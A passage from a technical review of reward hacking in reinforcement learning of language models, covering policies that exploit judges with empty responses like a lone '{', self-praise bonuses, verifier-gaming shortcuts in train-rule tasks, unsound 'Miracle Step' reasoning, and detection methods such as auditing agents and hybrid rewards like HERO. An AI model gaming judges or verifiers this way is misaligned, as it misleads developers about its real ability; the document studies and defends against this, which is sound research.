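| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | Step 301 | Step 383 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | Step 132 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | Step 454 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | Step 86 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | Step 75 |

Within each task, features with higher odds ratios led to earlier hacking. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that training spreads features that accompany correct work. Hacking that starts late can still do substantial damage. The policy that learned to praise its medical answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus.

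A policy that has found a feature must still be able to produce it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced three of them in at least 95% of attempts, but the set format in only 66%. Hacking also spread most slowly in the run that rewarded the set format.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict hacking before training. They studied judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference, and 14 kinds of empty response that such judges sometimes accept, like a lone "{" or "Thought process:". Their measure, exposure, is the number of times per step that the policy can expect a reward for one of these patterns:

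exposure = responses per step × pattern's share of responses × judge's acceptance rate

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 20% of the time has an exposure of 2.0, meaning the judge accepts it about twice per step. A pattern that makes up 0.3% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The policy will probably learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

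Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in 36 main runs with seven judges, and the model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of those runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest frequency in two. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern and predicted which one the model would exploit next, and three of the predictions were right.

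Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was a worse reward than the untuned version. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the untuned judge accepted it on 13%. When training started from the same policies on hard problems, the fine-tuned judge led to hacking in all three runs, and the untuned judge led to hacking in one.

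Hacking occurred only on problems that the policy rarely solved, which are also the problems where a developer most wants a judge's partial credit. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set alone, and it never did so on the easier set alone. The judges accepted the empty patterns equally often on both sets. But the policy earned few other rewards on hard problems, so each accepted pattern received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easier ones.

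Exposure predicts which exploit appears first but not which ones follow. In several runs, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first. The replicator equation explains this switch because, under it, a pattern grows only while its reward is above the group average. Once the first pattern fills most of the group, the average is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can grow.

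These predictions come from a somewhat artificial setting. The untrained model wrote the empty patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. The patterns made up about a quarter of those examples in the main runs, but the predictions were equally good in six later runs that used only 3% to 4%. In control runs without planted patterns, the policy didn't learn to hack within 300 steps. A stronger policy might also invent an exploit that nobody has listed, and its exposure would then be unknown.

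### Detecting hacking during training

A test before training can miss an exploit, so developers also need to look for reward hacking during training. Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but no information about the planted bonus. It compares early and late responses, looks for a feature that has become common, and narrows down when the change began.

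The agent found hacking in all six runs (last column of the table above). Hacking grows gradually, so its exact starting point is uncertain, and the researchers gave a range for each run. Four of the agent's estimates fell within the range, and the other two missed it by five and six steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately both missed the hacking in three runs. A single response that praises itself may look harmless, and the problem is clear only once such praise spreads. All six runs contained hacking, so this test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

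Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no other model, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to a question. Then they measure the probability the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric in its prompt. If the policy has been trained to meet the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities should be close.

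In the four runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the scores from the three leading models, and it peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The weak judge's score was still rising near the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. But the measure tracks how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

### What 58 studies have in common

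Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly delay learning, while errors that the policy can exploit cause plateaus or collapse. The survey also describes a middle group of errors, such as wrong reference answers, that follow a pattern the policy cannot exploit. In one study, using a model's own wrong answers as references lowered its average score on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the training data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

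These distinctions resolve some apparent contradictions. One study in the survey reversed rewards at random and found that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Another used wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes, and found that noisy data is destructive.

A judge's accuracy still roughly indicates whether training with it will improve the policy. The survey cites results from Yan and colleagues in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy on ordinary responses can't rule out an exploit. It didn't for the process reward models that led a policy to write fluent, wrong solutions, and one of those models had also withstood a direct search for inputs that would fool it.

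The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results rest on a single run or a single policy-judge pair. Hacking may depend on the model family. In one study that taught models to cheat before reinforcement learning, two Qwen models went on to cheat heavily, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is of similar size, cheated little or not at all.

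A bad reward can also appear to work when tested on Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they should not have improved the model. Researchers disagree about the cause, but memorised test questions may be part of it. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On AIME 2025, a newer test, most of the gain from random rewards disappeared.

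## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning, and how to detect them

Because an answer checker checks only the final answer, GRPO reinforces an unsound solution that reaches the right answer as strongly as a sound one. An example is cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) estimates how often correct answers come from unsound reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then read its solutions to problems from four test sets. They judged 152 of the 403 solutions with the right answer (38%) to be unsound.

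### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

The researchers sorted the unsound solutions into six types.

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even |
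| Miracle Steps | 21 | Writes confused working, then suddenly gives the correct x = 1003 |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which the largest one happens to be |
| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

(The counts add up to 131, so some of the 152 unsound solutions seem to be missing from this breakdown.)

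Some of these failures are much more serious than others. One extra sentence would fix the division by x, while cancelling digits gives the wrong result for almost any other fraction. The 38% therefore reflects a strict standard, and a more lenient grader would report a lower figure.

A model can miscount steps and still reach the right answer by coincidence. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid the operations one at a time but counted each operation as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still right because any two rounds return a point to its starting position, and so do six. A reward from an answer checker would reinforce the miscounting.

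Larger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. The researchers collected 32 questions that their small model had only ever answered correctly through unsound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected this way, these shares are weak evidence about ordinary questions. Also, o4-mini's solutions were so brief that they may have left out valid steps.

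One of the 32 questions asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found the only pair by trial, tried a few others without success, and concluded there were no more. A proof would need something like the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which shows that the left side is at least as large as the right and equals it only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

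### Sudden answers and memory

In a Miracle Step, a solution reaches the right result after working that is invalid or inconclusive. The researchers suspected that the model was recalling the answer from its training text. To test this, they made the model answer without any working and listed its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on the list for 83% of the solutions with Miracle Steps and 63% of the other unsound solutions.

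This shows that the model can often produce these answers without writing any steps. It may be recalling them, but it may also do part of the calculation internally, or the answers may be easy to guess, since a list of 64 candidates will often include small whole numbers. The comparison also uses few Miracle Steps, and 63% is already high. A stronger test would use problems published after the model's training data was collected.

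### Rewarding the solution instead of the answer

To discourage unsound solutions, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics target the six failures, for example by requiring solutions to state how their steps connect or to cover every case. They are meant to accept any valid method. Gemini scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce those scores. They then trained a new policy from the same starting model, using the reward model's score in place of the answer check.

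Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts at a problem gets the right answer. Verified Pass@N counts an attempt only if Gemini also judges its reasoning sound. On AIME 2024, the rubric reward raised Verified Pass@1024 from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from 8 to about 19 of the 30 problems.

Most of that gain also appears when only final answers are checked. The gap between ordinary and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, which implies that ordinary Pass@1024 rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. So 26 of the 35.9 points come from more problems with a right answer, and about 10 from the narrower gap.

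Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which give the policy more chances to make harmless mistakes, often while checking an answer it has already derived.

The judge that produced these figures closely resembles the reward. Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training data and judged the final results, and its judging instructions describe the same six failures. A policy that had only learned to score well with Gemini would also have improved on these measures. The count of Miracle Steps also leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave full rubric marks, so it would miss any jumps that the policy had learned to hide well enough to earn full marks.

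The human labels provide a partial check on this. The table compares them with Gemini's verdicts on right-answer solutions from both policies.

| Annotators' verdict | Gemini: sound | Gemini: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 462 | 93 | 555 |
| Unsound | 9 | 295 | 304 |

Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions and missed 3% of the unsound ones. Its rate of wrongly flagging sound solutions was about the same for both policies, at 16% for the answer-trained policy and 17% for the rubric-trained one. The annotators could consult language models, so their labels aren't entirely independent of judges like Gemini.

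A 3% miss rate matters more when one accepted solution is enough to count a problem as solved. If a policy generates 100 solutions to a problem that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, and Gemini has an independent 3% chance of missing the flaw in each, it will accept at least one of them 95% of the time. Verified Pass@1024 may therefore be too high for both policies.

The same labels also allow a comparison that doesn't involve Gemini's verdicts at all:

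| Policy's reward | Right and sound | Right but unsound | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 304 | 153 | 33% |

(These rows contain one more solution than the previous table.) By this count, the rubric reward produced 21% more sound solutions and about as many unsound ones. The improvement is real but much smaller than in the headline figures. The annotators read four attempts per problem, so their counts reflect typical solutions, while Pass@1024 reflects the best of 1,024 attempts.

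The reward model detected unsound solutions better than a process reward model or an untrained Qwen3-4B given a description of the six failures. However, 17.6% of the solutions with correct answers that it gave full marks were still unsound.

### The case for answer-only rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that checking only the answer already favours sound reasoning. Let s be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the probability that a sound response has the right answer, and β the same probability for an unsound one. The average reward is sα + (1 − s)β. Subtracting this from α and from β, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives the average advantages in a large group:

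sound: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −s(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for sound responses and negative for unsound ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

Suppose 20% of responses are sound, and 90% of the sound responses and 30% of the unsound ones have the right answer. The average advantage is +0.97 for sound responses and −0.24 for unsound ones. But 24 of every 42 right answers come from unsound reasoning, and each of these gets +1.18, the same as a right answer reached by sound reasoning. Training favours sound reasoning on average only because most unsound responses get the wrong answer.

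The theorem therefore depends on treating unsound reasoning as a single category. If one shortcut passes more often than sound reasoning, training can favour that shortcut even while it discourages unsound reasoning on average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

Earlier research had found that a model can catch up with its trained version if both get enough attempts, which suggests that training teaches the model nothing new. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with ByteDance's DAPO system stayed ahead of the original on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts.

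The untrained model's right answers on these tests often came from bad arguments. In a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the model assumed the rhombus was a square, placed the centre in two different positions, and still reached the correct answer, 480.

The advantage was smaller on easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning in each solution three times. The trained model still led on AIME when all three verdicts had to be favourable, but this requirement helps less than it seems to because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand, which is a weaker test than the 859 human labels for Gemini. Some of the gap could also come from presentation, since rewording alone changed a process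 reward model's scores in the experiment described earlier.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But on the easier training problems, almost every answer was right after 180 steps, while a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flaws. An answer-only reward can't correct these flaws, because a group in which every response passes provides no training signal.

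### When a shortcut passes more often than reasoning

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with a shortcut that always passes. A model reads descriptions of some trains and has to find a general rule for which ones go east. In a small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model should give a rule, such as "A train goes east if it has a red car", but it can instead repeat what it was told, such as "train0 goes east". A verifier that tests the output on the given trains accepts both.

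Helff and colleagues tell the two apart by renaming every train and car, leaving their colours and other features unchanged, and testing the same output again. The rule still sorts the trains correctly, but the list fails because nothing is called train0 any more. They applied this test to 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. In the table, a task counts as solved only if the model's output still works after the renaming, and an output that passes only before the renaming counts as a shortcut.

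| Model | Solved, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The original verifier would have credited GPT-5 nano with solving about 77% of the hardest tasks instead of 3%. Some shortcuts were harder to spot than a plain list. For example, GPT-5 once wrote a formula that looked like a rule but only named one car from each eastbound train.

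Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to training with exact verifiers, because the models they believe had no such training never used one. This comparison is weak. They had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained with exact verifiers, the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3, also used no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1, had more of this training and used 13.

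Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renames everything first. For the model trained with the original verifier, the rewards under the two verifiers began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The gap stayed near zero for the model trained with the renaming verifier.

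Wen and colleagues' assumption fails here. On hard tasks, an honest search for a rule usually fails while listing the trains always passes, so the shortcut succeeds more often. The experiment also shows that a developer can sometimes remove a shortcut with a better exact verifier instead of a judge. But renaming catches only solutions that depend on names, so a "rule" that strings together one unusual feature from each eastbound train would still pass.

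### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A policy can also reach the right answer without using the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures of how the answer relates to the text before it.

Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its original answer after only the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T of them. Then

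CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Here are two invented examples, with four cuts each and natural logarithms:

| Reasoning kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer settled in advance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Answer depends on the reasoning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

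Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with answer-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 had a CIR below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short barely changed the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

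Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks, so they trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning was 5 points less accurate on average than the one that answered immediately. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. When the model can learn to answer directly, the reward improves that ability and has little effect on the reasoning it writes out.

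These results conflict less with Wen and colleagues' than they seem to. Wen's group tested a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, which is hard to solve without written working. Yu's group used a much smaller model and puzzles such as rotating a matrix. The two groups also measured different properties, the soundness of the reasoning and its influence on the answer, and soundness can improve without influence increasing.

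Yu and colleagues raised both CIR and SR in two ways. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, they first had the model imitate 64 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini, then trained it with answer-only rewards. CIR was then about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and SR was about 0.65, compared with under 0.1. Adding either CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

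A policy could hack the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before scoring, and SR still improved.

### Checking steps with a theorem prover

A theorem prover can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but only after someone has translated both into formal logic. In *LogicReward* (2025), Xu, Fei and colleagues use a language model to translate and a prover called Isabelle to check. Their questions are in everyday language and typically ask whether a statement follows from some given facts. Each step gets a logic score of

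- 1 if Isabelle confirms the step
- 0 if the translation is well formed but the step fails
- the model's average token probability for the step if the translation is malformed.

The last rule creates a loophole. A step that doesn't translate can score 0.9 because the model wrote it confidently, while a clear but invalid step scores 0. The full reward also depends on how closely the premises match the given facts and whether the final answer is right.

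Reasoning written in ordinary language often omits assumptions that Isabelle needs, such as that "dad" and "father" mean the same thing. The translating model therefore adds unstated assumptions to each step, and if Isabelle still rejects the step, the model can revise them and try again. Isabelle checks only whether the conclusion follows from what it is given, so the added assumptions can make it accept invalid steps as well as valid ones. For example, "penguins fly" follows from "some birds fly" if the model adds the assumption that all birds do whatever some birds do.

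The checks were too slow for ordinary reinforcement learning, so Xu and colleagues used these scores to choose training examples from eight responses to each of about 6,000 questions. A Llama model trained this way averaged 71.4% over eight tests, compared with 66.0% when a process reward model chose the examples and 60.2% when GPT-4o did. The researchers also read a sample of 100 correct answers and found that their model's reasoning was free of flawed steps more often than Qwen3-8B's, by 11 points, and DeepSeek-R1-8B's, by 25. They call this faithfulness, but it is soundness in the terms used here.

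*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lean prover within GRPO training. For each question, the policy writes three sections, arguing in turn that a statement is true, that it is false, and that the facts don't settle it. The first two sections each include a formal proof, which Lean checks. Each section gets its own advantage, applied only to its tokens, in addition to an advantage for the whole response. An invalid proof can therefore lose credit even when the final answer is right.

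The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B as they added parts of the system.

| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original questions, no training | 80.7% |
| Questions with a Lean translation, no training | 90.0% |
| Translation and GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translation and GRPO with a reward for the whole response | 92.7% |
| Translation and separate rewards for each section | 93.7% |
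| The same, with repair of failed proofs during testing | 96.5% |

Translating the questions, before any training, produced the largest gain. Rewarding the sections separately, the step that uses the proof checks, added one point over ordinary GRPO. With 1,700 test questions, a difference that small could be due to chance. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when Chen and colleagues swapped the advantages between the true and false sections, so the rewards do need to be applied to the right text.

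These figures measure right answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more sound. The test also leaves out questions that are hard to formalise, because Chen and colleagues kept only those with a translation that passed Lean's checks. Lean never checks the section with the argument that the facts don't settle the question, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

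### What each test can detect

Most of these methods test either soundness, which depends only on the text, or faithfulness, which depends on how the model produced its answer.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human audit | Whether the steps justify the answer | A remembered answer behind a sound explanation |
| Judge with a rubric for the problem | The same, for far more solutions | Flaws outside the rubric, or hidden by good presentation |
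| Second model that sees only the reasoning | Whether the text contains enough to reach an answer | Errors that the second model repairs or repeats |
| Cutting the reasoning short | Whether the answer depends on the text | Invalid steps that the model really used |
| Renaming objects | Whether the solution relies on particular names | Bad rules that contain no names |
| Theorem prover | Whether each translated step follows | Mistranslations and false assumptions |

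Human audits are the standard for judging the other soundness tests, but people can't read the thousands of responses in each training step. A learned judge can, though it makes some errors. Gemini agreed with the annotators on 88% of individual solutions, but it agreed with them about every solution with a correct answer on only 69% of questions. That is accurate enough to compare two policies on average, but not to establish that a particular solution is sound.

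A high SR score doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. SR compares the second model's two answers with each other, so flawed reasoning that leads it to the same wrong answer twice gets the maximum score. A capable second model may also fill in missing steps. A low score is more informative, because it means the text leaves out something the second model needs.

Testing a model by cutting its reasoning short can mislead in both directions. If the model solves a problem in the first tenth of its text and spends the rest checking, most cuts leave the answer unchanged, so CIR is low even though the first tenth was essential. A high CIR shows that the text affects the answer, but not that the model followed the steps as written.

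Using both kinds of test on one solution can separate cases that look identical to an answer checker. These are the ideal results for four ways of reducing 16/64 to 1/4:

| Written method | Real source of the answer | Check of the steps | Answer when the reasoning is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 16 | The division | Pass | Changes |
| Divide by 16 | Memory | Pass | Stays the same |
| Cancel the sixes | The cancelling | Fail | Changes |
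| Cancel the sixes | Memory | Fail | Stays the same |

The solution in the second row contains no errors, so it is the hardest to detect by reading. In practice, the last column is a matter of degree, because a model may partly remember an answer and become more certain of it as it writes.

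## Combining an exact verifier with a learned judge

A developer who uses both an exact verifier and a learned judge must decide how much the judge can change the verifier's result. In the design described earlier, the judge re-marks only answers that a rule rejects. In other designs, the judge grades failed responses, or criticises responses while something else sets the reward.

### Adding the two scores

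The simplest combination adds the judge's score, multiplied by a weight, to the verifier's. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, describe what can go wrong. Their policy writes small Python tools, each with a schema that tells a model how to call it. If the schema named a function that wasn't in the code, the verifier gave the tool nothing. The judge only halved its own score for the same fault, and its weight was 0.5. A broken tool that the judge scored at 0.4 would therefore earn

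0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

This does harm mainly on tasks that the policy usually fails, because the broken tool's advantage depends on the rewards of the rest of its group. If the average reward is 1.5, training still makes the broken tool less likely. But if the other seven tools get a reward of 0, the average is 0.025 and the broken tool gets an advantage of +2.65. Even if one of the seven works and gets 1.3 while the other six get 0, the average is only 0.19, slightly below the broken tool's reward.

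The 0.2 is calculated rather than taken from the training log, because the system stopped processing such tools before they reached the judge. Tam and colleagues noticed the mismatch while investigating a run in which the share of tools that failed the structural check rose from 2.6% at step 5 to 28.6% at step 7. They think the judge had encouraged a style with many helper functions, and that the policy then made errors in the name the schema needed. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on seven steps of one run.

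One recommended fix is to set the judge's score to zero whenever the verifier's is zero. Another is to use the judge only to break ties between outputs that pass. Both stop broken outputs from earning credit, but they also remove all partial credit from groups where every output fails. Giving partial credit in those groups was one of the main reasons for adding a judge.

### Keeping right and wrong answers in separate bands

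HERO keeps this partial credit but confines it to a narrow range. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) built HERO from a rule-based checker and the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM. They first compared several graders on 750 responses from three models to the 250 hard-to-check questions that Xu and colleagues had collected.

| Grader | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted |
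|---|---|---|
| Verl, basic checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Verl, checker based on Math-Verify | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

With a low threshold, the reward model accepts nearly all the correct responses but almost half of the wrong ones. With a high threshold, it does worse than Verl's better checker in both columns. The reward model is more useful for ranking responses. In one training batch, Tao and colleagues compared responses to the same problem and measured how often the model scored one that passed the checker above one that failed. The median over problems was 92%, but for about one problem in seven the ranking was close to chance.

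HERO puts the responses to a problem into two bands, according to the checker's verdict. Within each band, let u be a response's position between the lowest reward-model score (u = 0) and the highest (u = 1). Its reward is then

failed: −α + 2αu

passed: 1 − β + 2βu

The constants α and β set the width of the bands. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 otherwise. With 0.1, failed responses get between −0.1 and 0.1, and passing ones get between 0.9 and 1.1. Here is an invented group with two passes, using GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation:

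| Responses | Checker | Reward model | HERO reward | Advantage | Advantage with checker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Pass | 9 | 1.1 | +1.94 | +1.73 |
| One | Pass | 5 | 0.9 | +1.48 | +1.73 |
| One | Fail | 7 | 0.1 | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| Four | Fail | 2 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| One | Fail | −3 | −0.1 | −0.80 | −0.58 |

The reward model scored the failed response at 7 and the passing one at 5, but the bands still give the passing response the higher reward. If the checker is wrong and the response scored at 7 is a correct answer in an unfamiliar format, HERO still makes it less likely, though by less than the checker alone would. In a mixed group, the bands therefore guard well against the judge's false positives but do little about the checker's false negatives.

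### What the division does to the bands

Suppose instead that all eight responses fail. The table shows the advantages with and without division by the standard deviation.

| Responses | Reward model | HERO reward | Advantage, divided | Advantage, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 0.1 | +2.00 | +0.10 |
| Six | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | −3 | −0.1 | −2.00 | −0.10 |

With the division, the best response in the all-failure group gets a larger advantage than the best correct response in the mixed group. A narrower band wouldn't change this, because the division removes the scale of the rewards. The band therefore limits the judge's influence only in mixed groups. Without the division, the best failed response gets +0.10 and the best correct response in the mixed group gets +0.85, so the band limits the judge's influence in all-failure groups too.

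Even then, the formula always stretches the scores in a band to fill the band's full width. Two failed responses that the reward model scored 2.000 and 2.001 would end up as far apart as if it had scored them −3 and 7.

HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If s is the standard deviation of those scores for one problem and s̄ is its running average over problems, every reward for the problem is multiplied by

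w = w_min + (w_max − w_min)/(1 + e^(−k(s − s̄)))

The main text sets w_min to 0.5, w_max to 2 and k to 5, while the appendix lists 0.4, 3 and 6. With the main-text values, a problem with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. A spread one point above average gives 1.99 and one point below gives 0.51, so for a reward model whose scores range over many points, the weight almost switches between its minimum and maximum. The spread measures only how far apart the reward model scores the responses, whether or not those scores are right, although Tao and colleagues treat it as a sign of difficulty.

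Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this weight for every problem, including those with mixed groups:

(w·r_i − w·mean)/(w·std) = (r_i − mean)/std

The paper describes its training method as GRPO but does not state whether it keeps the division. It reports higher scores with the weight than without it, 62.0 against 60.8 on average for easily checked tests and 73.2 against 69.4 on the 250 hard-to-check questions. If the researchers applied the formula as printed and then did the division, these gains must be chance. The weight would have a real effect if they left out the division or applied the weight to the advantages afterwards. Their name for the method, "advantage reweighting", suggests the latter. Anyone copying the method would need to do one or the other for the weight to have an effect.

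### How well HERO trains a model

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on three sets of problems: 2,000 that are easy to check, 2,000 that are hard to check, and a mix of 1,000 of each. They tested it on four sets of problems with easily checked answers and on two sets where GPT-4o compared the model's answers with a reference. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2 on the easily checked tests and 47.1 on the others.

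| Training problems | Tests | Checker alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easily checked | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Hard to check | Easily checked | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Mixed | Easily checked | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

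HERO did best in every row. When the training problems were hard to check, training with the checker alone left the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests than before training. Nearly all of HERO's gain there could have come from the reward model. When the training problems were easy to check, the checker alone did better than the reward model alone, and HERO beat the checker by 3.7 points. Just over half of that lead comes from AMC, one of the four tests.

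For training with the reward model alone, the paper reports identical scores on all four easily checked tests whether the training problems were hard to check or mixed, so one set may be a copying error. A separate plot shows that during training on hard-to-check problems with this reward, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% by step 100, while the reward kept rising. The table's scores presumably come from before this drop, so HERO's lead of 1.7 points in the second row understates its advantage for a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

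Tao and colleagues generated solutions to the problems and labeled a problem "hard to check" if the checker rejected the answer. Some of those answers must have been wrong, so the set probably contains difficult problems as well as problems whose answers have awkward formats. This may be why Qwen3-4B learned less from this set than from the easy set, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues' policy learned more from problems whose answers were hard to check.

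The same paper also tested adding the checker's and reward model's scores, with the checker given 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. The trained model averaged between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easily checked tests and scored between 60.2 and 61.4 on the 250 hard-to-check questions. Training with the checker alone had produced scores of 58.3 and 61.0, so adding the reward model's score brought no clear benefit at any weight. HERO reached 62.0 on the easily checked tests and 73.2 on the hard-to-check questions.

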